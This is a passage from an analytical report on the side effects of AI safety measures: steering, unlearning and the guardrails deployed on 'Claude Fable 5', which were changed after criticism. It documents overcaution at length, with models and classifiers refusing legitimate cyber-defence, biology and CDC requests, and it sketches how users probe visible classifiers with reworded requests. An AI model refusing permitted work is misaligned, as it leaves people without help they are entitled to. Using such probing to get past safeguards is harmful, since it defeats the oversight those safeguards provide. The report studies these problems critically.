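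A symmetric score can therefore get only one sign right in each pair whose effects have opposite signs, which limits it to predicting the correct sign for 87% to 91% of the effects in all these pairs. Cosine similarity performs much worse than this limit allows. It explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours not used in the fitting, and only about 1% in Gemma-3-12B. The best of five refined versions reached 23%. The best version differed between models, and a developer could identify it only by measuring the side effects first.

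The refusal check also failed, because directions more similar to the refusal direction didn't increase refusals more. The correlations were between −0.11 and −0.22, and the data ruled out a positive correlation large enough to be useful.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reached a compatible result with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour changed another, similarity was weakly related to the direction of the change (rank correlation 0.29) and almost unrelated to its size (0.04). A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Developers therefore have a reason to test for a side effect when similarity is high, but they cannot justify skipping the test just because similarity is low.

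### Forecasting the side effects of steering

The forecast that Ong and colleagues developed follows the steering direction part of the way through the model. Steering enters at one layer, and they read the model's behaviour from its activations four or five layers later. They first learn a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. They also train a linear probe r_j for each behaviour, which estimates from the later activations how strongly an answer shows that behaviour. The predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j is

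M̂_ij = (Wv_i) · r_j,

where v_i is the steering direction. A positive result means that j should become stronger, and a negative one that it should become weaker.

This formula allows asymmetric effects because it uses a direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one. For simplicity, suppose that W leaves directions unchanged. Let thoroughness have direction (1, 0) and probe (1, −0.5), and let uncertainty have direction (0, 1) and probe (0.5, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then changes uncertainty by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = +0.5, while steering towards uncertainty changes thoroughness by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5. A prediction based on cosine similarity would be no effect either way, because the two directions are perpendicular.

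The forecast predicted the correct sign for 68% of the tenth of effects it rated largest in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well by the same measure, at 66%, 75% and 67%. On matched cases, the forecast was more accurate by one to four percentage points, which could be chance. The forecast's clearest advantage for predicting signs is that it covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering direction.

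The forecast ranked all the side effects of a direction better than cosine similarity did, but its rank correlations with the measured effects were only 0.27 to 0.39, while noise in the measurements would have allowed about 0.8 to 0.9. When it flagged the top tenth of pairs, it caught only 18% to 23% of the largest effects, though it got the sign right for at least 90% of those. Flagging half of all pairs caught 62% to 69%. The forecast's warnings are therefore worth acting on, but a missing warning is very weak evidence that there is no large side effect.

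Past measurements predicted the size of side effects better than the forecast did. Some behaviours shift easily whatever the developer steers. When Ong and colleagues ranked behaviours by how much they had shifted under other steering directions, between 42% and 54% of the top five picks were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. Copying the side effects of the most similar direction already measured in the same model also gave better rankings overall. A developer that has measured many steering directions can therefore use its records to predict the side effects of a new one. Other developers can't simply reuse those records, because side effects differ between models.

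Forecasts were weaker for safety, with a rank correlation of 0.18 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 in Qwen on four core safety behaviours. On a broader set of ten, the correlation fell to 0.11 and 0.07, which was worse than assuming that each behaviour would move by its usual amount. The prompts tested ordinary and borderline requests, not determined attempts to get around refusals, so even a perfect forecast of these scores wouldn't show whether a steered model resists attack.

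All the scores depend on the judge. A second judge from another company's model family agreed closely with the first, but two language models can make the same mistake. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher's ratings and the judge's scores met the preset standard for agreement on only four behaviours, including detection of harmful intent. Developers that adopted the same judge would also share its mistakes.

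The forecast doesn't save much work for a single measure. Measuring one new direction takes 1,920 answers (96 × 20), while fitting the forecast took between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers. The forecast becomes useful when a developer wants to compare dozens of candidate directions and then test the few that look best.

### Whether there is a safe strength

Developers can weaken steering until its side effects are tolerable, but this only helps if some useful effect remains. Raj looked for settings that met both conditions in 56 cases, covering seven behaviours, four models and both steering directions. The behaviours included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and willingness to accept correction.

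In each case, Raj first chose the layer where steering worked best, then the strength that had the largest intended effect without reducing ability beyond a set limit. The limit was a drop of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests, covering academic knowledge, school science and common sense. A setting qualified only if the pessimistic end of its 95% confidence interval was within the limit. Raj then fixed the chosen setting and tested it on new questions.

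| Permitted loss on each test | Cases with a usable setting at first | Settings that also passed on new questions | Share of settings that passed | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The intended effect was almost the same on new questions as on the old ones. With a 1-point limit on lost ability, 23 of the 24 settings still worked on the new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Developers that use the same questions to choose a strength and report its side effects are therefore likely to understate the harm, even if they are honest.

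Raj acknowledges that some of the failures at the 1-point limit may be due to the small size of the tests. Suppose that steering makes 2.5% of answers newly right and another 2.5% newly wrong. On a test of 1,500 questions, the margin of error would be about one point either way, so this harmless setting would fail the 1-point limit about half the time. A shared test with a strict limit needs more questions, or it will reject good measures.

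The limits also protected only the abilities they covered. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on a separate set of school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.24 points. The set had only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, so the size of the loss in any one case is uncertain. The average loss is still a serious concern for developers whose users do mathematics.

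Yang and colleagues are less optimistic about steering. Their SteerScope comparison tested steering methods on 500 concepts in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They scored how clearly answers expressed each concept from 0 to 2, and averaged eleven side-effect measures on a common scale. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, while average performance on the side-effect measures fell by 0.11 and 0.12. Simple directions computed from differences between averages, the kind that Ong and colleagues used and Raj tested, generally had worse tradeoffs than methods that learn the intervention through training.

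At low strengths, some methods in SteerScope improved other measures. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that the steered concept was connected to the other abilities rather than that a small disturbance helps the model. Low strengths caused little or no measured harm, but the intended effect was also weak.

The two studies can both be right, because a steering setting can be tolerable and still be worse than a prompt. Raj looked for settings that stay within a fixed loss on three tests, and usually found one when the limit was 3 points. Yang and colleagues compared steering with a well-written prompt on many more measures, and got a less favourable result. Raj's mathematics result also suggests that many of the usable settings would fail if the limit covered more abilities. A developer can reasonably claim that a steering strength is safe on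 the tests the developer names, but not that it is safe in general.

Raj also checked whether steering that worked on multiple-choice questions worked in written answers. It did for sycophancy, where the average score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering against hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. These averages come from 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings. They are still good reason not to approve a measure against hallucination on multiple-choice results alone, since it might increase hallucination in written answers.

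### What unlearning removes by accident

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of searching for harmless knowledge that models had lost through unlearning. First, the researchers took keywords from the texts to be forgotten and had a language model write harmless questions about them. Second, they trained another model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly. They removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forgotten texts.

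The study tested four unlearning methods on models of about 7 billion parameters. One method, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted texts, which here were about biology. The other three train the model further against the unwanted answers and add different protections for retained knowledge. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or nonsensical.

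| Method | Score on a standard knowledge test (MMLU), before and after | Neighbouring questions with the worst score after unlearning | Searched-out questions with the worst score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% → 57.4% | 45.7% | 98.7% |
| LLMU | 53.5% → 51.2% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| GAKL | 53.5% → 51.6% | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPOGD | 53.5% → 53.6% | 31.7% | 82.3% |

Before unlearning, the model received the worst score on none of the neighbouring questions and at most 1% of the others. After RMU, its score on the standard test fell by only about one percentage point, but it could no longer give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, which is a substantial loss for a biology student.

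The 98.7% figure comes from 75 questions that Ko and colleagues kept because the altered model had failed them, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see a failure. The figures for neighbouring questions are more informative, because the researchers wrote those questions without looking at the altered model's answers. But these questions, 105 for RMU and 161 for the other methods, cover only a small area around the forgotten texts. Standard tests caught some of the side effects. LLMU lost more than ten percentage points on an easy science test and scored noticeably lower in conversation, so a developer running several of them would have noticed something wrong.

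Scores on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, were misleading. They rose under the three methods other than RMU, and Ko and colleagues think this was probably because the texts used to protect retained knowledge included the test. A shared test for unlearning therefore has to use questions that the developer didn't train on.

Ko and colleagues tried two ways to repair the damage, and neither fully worked. They first trained one altered model further on the harmless questions it had failed. Its answers to the neighbouring questions recovered, but some harmful answers came back, and a new search found more gaps. They then added the failed questions to the protected texts and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds the harmful answers did not return, but the share of neighbouring questions with the worst score went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then up to 65.2% and down to 27.6%. In each round,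 a new search again found questions that the model failed.

A repair can do more harm than the damage it was meant to fix. Developers should test each repaired version as a new safety measure, using new questions as well as the old ones.

### Forecasting the damage from unlearning

Su and colleagues studied how far the damage from unlearning spreads and whether a developer can forecast it. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew ten sets of 50 passages from each, and used three methods to make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn each set separately. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting a text.

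Damage was smaller on text less related to the forgotten passages, but it didn't disappear. Under gradient ascent, Llama's perplexity rose by an average factor of 5.20 on the forgotten passages, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 on other topics. The two more careful methods did much less damage but also had much less effect on the forgotten passages, where perplexity rose by a factor of 1.05 to 1.65.

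Perplexity can make the loss of knowledge look larger than it is. On multiple-choice questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.1% for the passages it was meant to forget, a drop of 9.3 percentage points. Accuracy also fell by 3.6 points for passages on the same topic and 2.9 points for passages on other topics, so the loss on unrelated topics was about a third of the intended loss. A developer using this method would have damaged the model's knowledge of unrelated topics without removing most of the knowledge it targeted.

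The forecast predicts how much of the intended damage will reach another set of texts. Writing P for perplexity, Su and colleagues define this share as

ρ = log(P after / P before, other texts) / log(P after / P before, forgotten texts).

A value of 0 means the other texts were unaffected, and 1 means they were affected as much as the target. With the average factors just given for Llama, the value for unrelated topics would be log 2.42 / log 5.20, or about 0.54.

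Statistical models predicted ρ for a new forgotten set from 80 features of the texts, such as length, variety of wording and distance in meaning between the two sets. Distance mattered most, and with all three unlearning methods the damage was greater for texts closer in meaning to the forgotten set. For one topic kept out of the fitting, the best statistical model explained 58% to 89% of the variation in ρ, depending on the language model and the unlearning method.

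A developer should expect worse results than these, because it would have to choose a statistical model before seeing the actual damage. For Qwen with gradient ascent, the statistical model that did best in cross-validation explained 87% of the variation in cross-validation but only 50% on the new topic. A simpler statistical model fell only from 79% to 75%. The paper's accuracy figures also conflict. For Llama with the method UNDIAL, one analysis gives a rank correlation of at least 0.86 between forecast and damage, and another gives 0.59 under what should be the same procedure.

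The forecast takes little work to produce, but fitting it beforehand takes a lot. Su and colleagues fitted it to the results of unlearning 90 other sets, separately for each language model and method. A company planning one large removal of biological knowledge would learn more by removing the knowledge from a copy of its model and testing the copy. A company that receives many small removal requests could use the forecast to decide which ones to examine closely.

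Unlearning also has a limit that studying the texts can't overcome. Ideally, it would produce the model the developer would have had without training on the unwanted texts. A local method, which adjusts the finished model using only those texts, can't always produce that model because the right adjustment depends on the order in which the model learned.

A toy model with two numbers, a and b, both starting at zero, shows why. The model should keep the fact a = 1 and forget the fact a + b = 2. Training on a fact moves the numbers the shortest distance that makes the fact true, so a model trained only on the fact to keep would end at a = 1 and b = 0.

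Suppose the model learns the fact to keep first, which moves it to (1, 0). Learning the fact to forget then moves it to (1.5, 0.5). Since the fact to forget depends equally on a and b, a local method changes both by the same amount. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives (1, 0), which is the ideal result.

If the model learns the fact to forget first, it moves to (1, 1), where the fact to keep is already true. The local method subtracts equal amounts from a and b, so it can't turn (1, 1) into (1, 0). To bring a + b down to 1, as in the ideal model, it has to move to (0.5, 0.5), which ruins the fact to keep. The same method gives a perfect result on the same facts when the model learns them in the opposite order.

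A real language model is far more complicated, and unlearning methods that also train on retained texts can make other adjustments. But these methods directly protect only what the retained texts cover, which is consistent with the gaps that Ko and colleagues repeatedly found. Two developers with the same training data could therefore see different side effects from the same unlearning method.

### What a common test could catch

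Direct tests before deployment are now much more reliable than forecasts. For steering, a shared test could score a wide range of behaviours at the strength the developer plans to use, and again on new prompts. It would probably detect most shifts in style, clear losses of fluency and drops of several points in any ability it covers. The test should include written answers as well as multiple-choice ones, and languages other than English. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods across languages on the smaller model, and 11 of them reduced the relevance of answers to the instruction more in other languages than in English.

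For unlearning, the test would need to include open-ended questions about harmless topics close to the removed one. Each altered model has its own gaps, so a fixed list of questions would miss some. A shared auditor could search for questions that each developer's model answers badly, using the same method and amount of computing for every model, and then test every model on all the questions found. Because a thorough search will turn up some bad answers from any model, the auditor should also run it on each model as it was before unlearning and count only the difference as a side effect.

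Forecasts would improve the test by helping the auditor decide where to look, but a favourable forecast would not replace the test. If a steering measure is forecast to change how the model handles medical questions, the auditor can write more medical questions. If many of the developer's users work on a topic close in meaning to the forgotten texts, the auditor can look for side effects on that topic first.

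Such a test would still miss an ability that nobody listed, as Raj's limits missed mathematics. It would reveal little about attackers who adapt to the measure. It would also miss interactions between measures if the developer tested each one separately and then deployed several together. The researchers in these studies steered one behaviour or ran one unlearning method at a time, but a commercial system may combine steering with a safety classifier and other safeguards. Developers need to test the combination as well, and they may still disagree about whether that test is good enough.

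### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

The best evidence about how model size affects side effects comes from comparisons within a model family, but there is little of it. In Ong and colleagues' two Gemma models, 33% of the behaviour pairs showed a significant effect at 4 billion parameters and 49% at 12 billion. The researchers also used a wider range of steering strengths on the larger model, so size may not explain the increase. In SteerScope, A-PSR had about the same average side effects at 9 billion parameters as at 2 billion. Two sizes in each of two families are too few to establish a trend that would extend to a model many times larger.

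A very large model might keep neighbouring topics more separate, which would make unlearning cleaner, or it might connect more topics, which would spread the damage further. Raj adds that the results may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word.

Large systems also do longer tasks than these studies tested. If steering reduced a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, a test of single answers could easily miss the change, and the strictest limit Raj used would permit it. But on a 50-step task where every step must be right, the chance of success would fall from 61% to 36%. A developer whose model writes software for hours at a time should therefore measure success on whole tasks, whatever tests of single answers show.

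Some findings are likely to carry over to larger models because they don't depend on specific numbers. A symmetric score can't predict opposite effects in a model of any size. Choosing a setting and judging it on the same questions will make it look better than it is, and a test can't reveal losses in abilities it doesn't cover. The percentages are much less likely to carry over. A large developer shouldn't cite the 3-point results from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as evidence that its steering is safe, and its critics shouldn't cite the 45.7% failure rate on neighbouring questions as the damage to expect from its unlearning.

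The developer would have to repeat the measurements on its own model, and it probably has enough computing power to do so. Ong and colleagues needed between 72 and 102 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to generate the answers for all the behaviours in one model. If computing time grows in proportion to model size, a model 100 times as large would need 7,200 to 10,200 GPU-hours for the full set of measurements. Testing one steering direction would take only 110 to 150 GPU-hours, and scoring the answers would take no more computation than it does for a small model.

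## How deployed guardrails misfired and were corrected

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and changed its guardrails at least three times over the next two months. It had hidden one safeguard from users and deliberately set others very broadly. It tightened one safeguard after the US government intervened. Most of the figures on these events come from Anthropic.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

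At launch, Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier fired, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. When someone asked for help developing frontier language models, for instance with the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, Anthropic had Fable 5 still answer, but less well and without any notice.

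*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which listed "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

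This wording doesn't establish that Anthropic ever steered Fable 5's activations in public use. Anthropic's revised card of 11 June says only that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That could mean steering, but it could also mean a rewritten prompt or fine-tuned weights that the system switches on for certain requests. The case is therefore evidence about hidden safeguards, not about the side effects of steering.

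The revised card does report one side effect. Early prototypes of the guardrail caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, the version of the model for vetted partners. Anthropic was monitoring the model for signs of distress, which rose with the failures, but the launched guardrail didn't raise them. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how often the launched guardrail spoiled answers to harmless questions.

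Critics learned of the safeguard from page 13 of a 319-page document and began protesting within hours. Some objected to the secrecy because users could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best, and academics who tested the model could unknowingly publish wrong results.

Others accused Anthropic of self-interest. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters for biology and security were frustrating but consistent. He asked why AI research, where Anthropic competes, had no such filter, and called the hidden safeguard a market entrenchment tactic. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, whom Willison also quotes, argued that a company that wants to slow progress should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it.

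Anthropic worries about speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards. This would justify an exemption for Anthropic only if its own safeguards are better, and Anthropic is the one judging whether they are.

When Anthropic changed the policy, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. It said that a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, and that it could ship one quickly with very few false positives.

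A visible safeguard does make probing easier. Suppose a visible classifier catches 95% of the ways to word a forbidden request. A user who tries 20 wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, and can tell which one worked because no notice appears. With a hidden safeguard, the user would have to judge the quality of each answer to tell.

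But Anthropic had announced the safeguard, so rival developers knew to look for it, and they have the staff to run the same task on several models and compare the answers. A student whose harmless question set off the safeguard would be much less likely to notice.

The claim of very few false positives is also hard to check. A safeguard that affected 0.03% of traffic could be right every time if genuine frontier-development requests made up 0.03% of traffic, but it would be wrong at least two times in three if they made up 0.01%. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic said the safeguard wouldn't affect the vast majority of coding work. User complaints would help settle such a dispute, but users can't complain about a safeguard they don't notice.

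Understanding AI reports that on the evening of 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It warned in a statement to Goldman (2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust.

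A desire to move quickly could explain the secrecy, even if Anthropic had no wish to hold back rivals. But speed also had commercial value, since Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. If he is right, the episode also harmed other developers, because the public will be more suspicious of the next safeguard any of them introduces.

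### Blocking almost everything in biology and security

The revised system card explains that Anthropic put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and left precision for later. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the choice by comparing it with delaying the release. Anthropic wasn't going to release the model without safeguards, and if it had waited, Opus 4.8 would have answered every question instead of only those that fell back to it. On this view, users who encounter a false positive miss an improvement but are no worse off than before the release.

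The defence works well for people who use Anthropic's own apps, where the fallback is automatic. In the main programming interface, Fable 5 returned a refusal with a reason unless the software's developer had set up a fallback, so a program that expected an answer might stop.

Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted by Interconnects, said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That figure depends heavily on how many people ask about biology or security. If 3% of sessions touched on biology and all of them fell back, the other 97% would still involve no fallback, but biologists would get almost no benefit from the new model.

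Anthropic's results are less favorable on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A safety refusal interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards seem to have erased about 70% of the improvement over Opus 4.8, although some of these gaps may be due to chance.

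As with steering, small error rates add up over long tasks. If a classifier wrongly flags one step in 200, about 22% of 50-step tasks will have at least one false alarm, which here downgrades everything that follows.

Anthropic's refusal tests also missed some errors on short questions, such as the fallback on "What is protein?". The system card reports very low refusal rates for harmless requests, but only in areas such as Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The fallback on the protein question had stopped by the time Understanding AI published its article that week.

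### The suspension and the stricter classifier

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of the bypass Amazon researchers had found. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

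All Fable 5 users lost access for the 19 days of the suspension, including people who had never asked about biology or security. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Fable 5 came back with the stricter security classifier, which blocks the bypass. The classifier causes more false positives in coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

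The suspension also changed developers' incentives. If one reported bypass can take a product off the market for nearly three weeks, a company has a reason to block more than the danger of misuse alone would justify. The extra blocking makes the product less useful, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it protects the public rather than sales. Anthropic is drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with other companies, which might make the official response to a minor bypass more predictable.

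### What the August update corrected

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on 7 August, 59 days after launch. It had consulted experts inside and outside the company on new rules that described harmless uses in detail. In Anthropic's own testing, the new classifier caused about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Users could ask about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework with much less interruption.

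By Anthropic's new standard, then, roughly 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks under the old classifier were unnecessary, unless the new classifier misses more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often. Judging the guardrail requires that rate as well as the reduction in fallbacks, because switching the classifier off would eliminate them entirely.

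Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their work. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme that lets life scientists use several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

Developers are cautious because some people do seek dangerous help. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed. In May 2026, a user affiliated with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application to fund research on making a virus more transmissible. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models. Anthropic acknowledges that vaccine research often needs the same methods as work on a weapon. The five cases support having a biology guardrail, but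 they aren't enough to decide how broad it should be, because they don't show how many honest researchers it turns away for each suspicious user.

In September Anthropic loosened part of the security guardrail as well. According to its system card, the next version, Fable 5.1, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June the company had cited finding vulnerabilities as an example of the ambiguous requests its classifiers blocked.

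### Defenders and disease-control staff

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, measured how often models refuse to help with legitimate security work. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, and the models refused 12.2%.

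Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them), 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities and 18.9% of requests about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about reading system logs.

| Model | Developer | Share of requests refused |
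|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 6.6% |

All three models date from 2024, and the study didn't include a Google model. It attributes the refusals to the models' safety training, so it doesn't test separate classifiers like those on Fable 5. Comparable figures for the guardrails that OpenAI, Google and Meta use today are scarce. These rates therefore don't show which company now blocks the most legitimate work. The study also didn't measure how often each model would have helped an attacker, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a model has better guardrails.

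It is also somewhat unclear what the 12.2% covers. The paper says it combines outright refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to use. The lead author's summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes it as the rate of outright refusal and says counting vague answers would raise it.

According to the paper's summary, vocabulary was the strongest signal of whether a model would refuse. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But these percentages imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words, and that those requests accounted for roughly one refusal in eight. The paper's statistical test also suggests that vocabulary is a weak predictor. Given one refused request and one answered request, a program that used the researchers' list of words and claims of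 authorisation could pick out the refused one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning was right 83% of the time. A developer would therefore have to retrain the model on examples of legitimate defensive work, because removing a few words from a blocklist wouldn't fix the problem.

Models were more likely to refuse users who said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Both accounts describe the rewritten requests as ones the models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, part of the fall may be chance, because a model may answer a request it refused before. Still, nothing in the results suggests that stating one's role helped, and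 it is sensible for a model to ignore such statements, since attackers can make them too. A developer that wants to serve defenders has to check who they are outside the conversation, as Anthropic's programme for life scientists does.

Refusals disrupt automated systems more than they disrupt people. A student who is refused can reword the question or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated defender may fail silently, reporting that it has finished while leaving a system exposed.

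A guardrail may also have hindered disease control. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting, states that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. The outbreak began on a cruise ship, and the virus was first identified on 2 May (Fortune, 2026). *CDC Officially Ends Hantavirus Response as Outbreak Risk Recedes* (AJMC, 2026) reports that the CDC ended its response on 24 June, and counts 12 confirmed cases and one probable case on the ship, with three deaths.

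Fable 5 is unlikely to have been responsible, since it was available for only about three days of that period. An earlier Claude model is the more likely cause. In May, a user in the online discussion *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* reported that Claude answered general questions about the virus but flagged a question about developing a vaccine. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with a guardrail that treats vaccine development as dual-use.

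The harm from the blocking is hard to estimate because the blocked researchers may have had a substitute. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that the CDC's parent department had told its employees to stop using Claude, while ChatGPT and Gemini remained available for approved work. It also isn't clear how the researchers came to be using Claude.

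### How each fault came to light

The people best placed to notice a fault differed from case to case, and so did the time it took to correct it.

| Fault | Who noticed it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits on help with frontier models | Outside readers of the system card | About a day to announce a change |
| Fallback on "What is protein?" | A journalist who saw the notice | A day or so |
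| Broad blocking of biology | Anthropic, before launch | 59 days, including 19 under suspension |
| More false positives in coding | Anthropic, when it announced the classifier | Promised, without a date |
| Refusals during the cyber-defence competition | Scale's researchers, from saved requests | Study published 21 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release |
| Blocking of CDC researchers | Presumably the researchers themselves | Unknown; press coverage came a month after the CDC's response ended |

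Anthropic could reverse the hidden safeguard quickly because doing so required only a decision and an existing fallback system. Correcting the biology classifier required new rules, new data and more training. The size of the protest probably mattered too, because AI researchers have larger audiences than a student whose biology question was blocked.

Anthropic supplied four figures for Fable 5: the 0.03% of traffic affected, the 95% of sessions without a fallback, the 20.9% of interrupted attempts and the 85% reduction. The outside evidence on how Fable 5's guardrails treated harmless requests consists mostly of individual examples. The 20.9% figure is the most credible of the four because it is unflattering and outsiders could try to reproduce it on a public benchmark. An outside auditor could check the 85% figure by running the same harmless and dangerous questions through the old and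 new classifiers.

Telling other developers and users about the hidden safeguard two weeks before launch would probably have prevented the dispute over it. Critics objected to the policy itself, so they could have raised their objections before anyone received a weakened answer. A trial would have been much less useful because the safeguard would have affected about 300 requests in a million. Even if all 300 answers had become worthless, the overall share of good answers would have fallen by only 0.03 percentage points, which no general measure of quality would detect. Anthropic would have needed to separately test requests about frontier development and harmless requests similar to them.

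For the protein question, a trial would have helped more than notice. A developer can run a new classifier on real conversations without letting it block anything, then examine what it would have flagged. Anthropic already analysed 40,000 conversations per model from its chat app for its research on the model's expressed emotions, using comparisons it ran before deployment. If a classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain about 40 errors, enough to reveal the most common kinds.

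Neither step would have changed much about the broad biology block, because Anthropic had expected the false positives and decided to accept them. A verification programme ready at launch would have helped biologists more.

An urgent measure like the stricter security classifier could reasonably skip a trial at first. Under the rule suggested earlier, an emergency measure lapses after six weeks unless it passes a normal trial. If Anthropic had followed that rule, it would have had to show by mid-August how many harmless coding requests the classifier blocked. The trial could have included requests like those from the cyber-defence competition, which are realistic and known to be legitimate.

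An ordinary trial would probably have missed the hantavirus problem. In a normal week, few or no users are responding to an outbreak, so even a large sample might contain no requests from people who are. A developer would have to write test requests in advance with help from public health agencies, and give those agencies a way to reach someone who can lift a block within hours.

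## What present agreements and competition law permit

Anthropic made most of the decisions about Fable 5's guardrails itself. The US government intervened in June 2026 because the guardrails had failed to block something. Most existing rules, and the main proposals before Congress, also focus on whether a model is dangerous, so they cover a safety measure's side effects only when those effects make the model more dangerous.

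### Rules about dangerous models

A company's safety framework typically defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs at each level. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly commit to common capability thresholds for deploying models. Such a framework can require a developer to add a guardrail without requiring it to check the guardrail's side effects. For example, a classifier that blocks all biology requests would meet a requirement to prevent misuse at least as well as one that blocks only dangerous requests.

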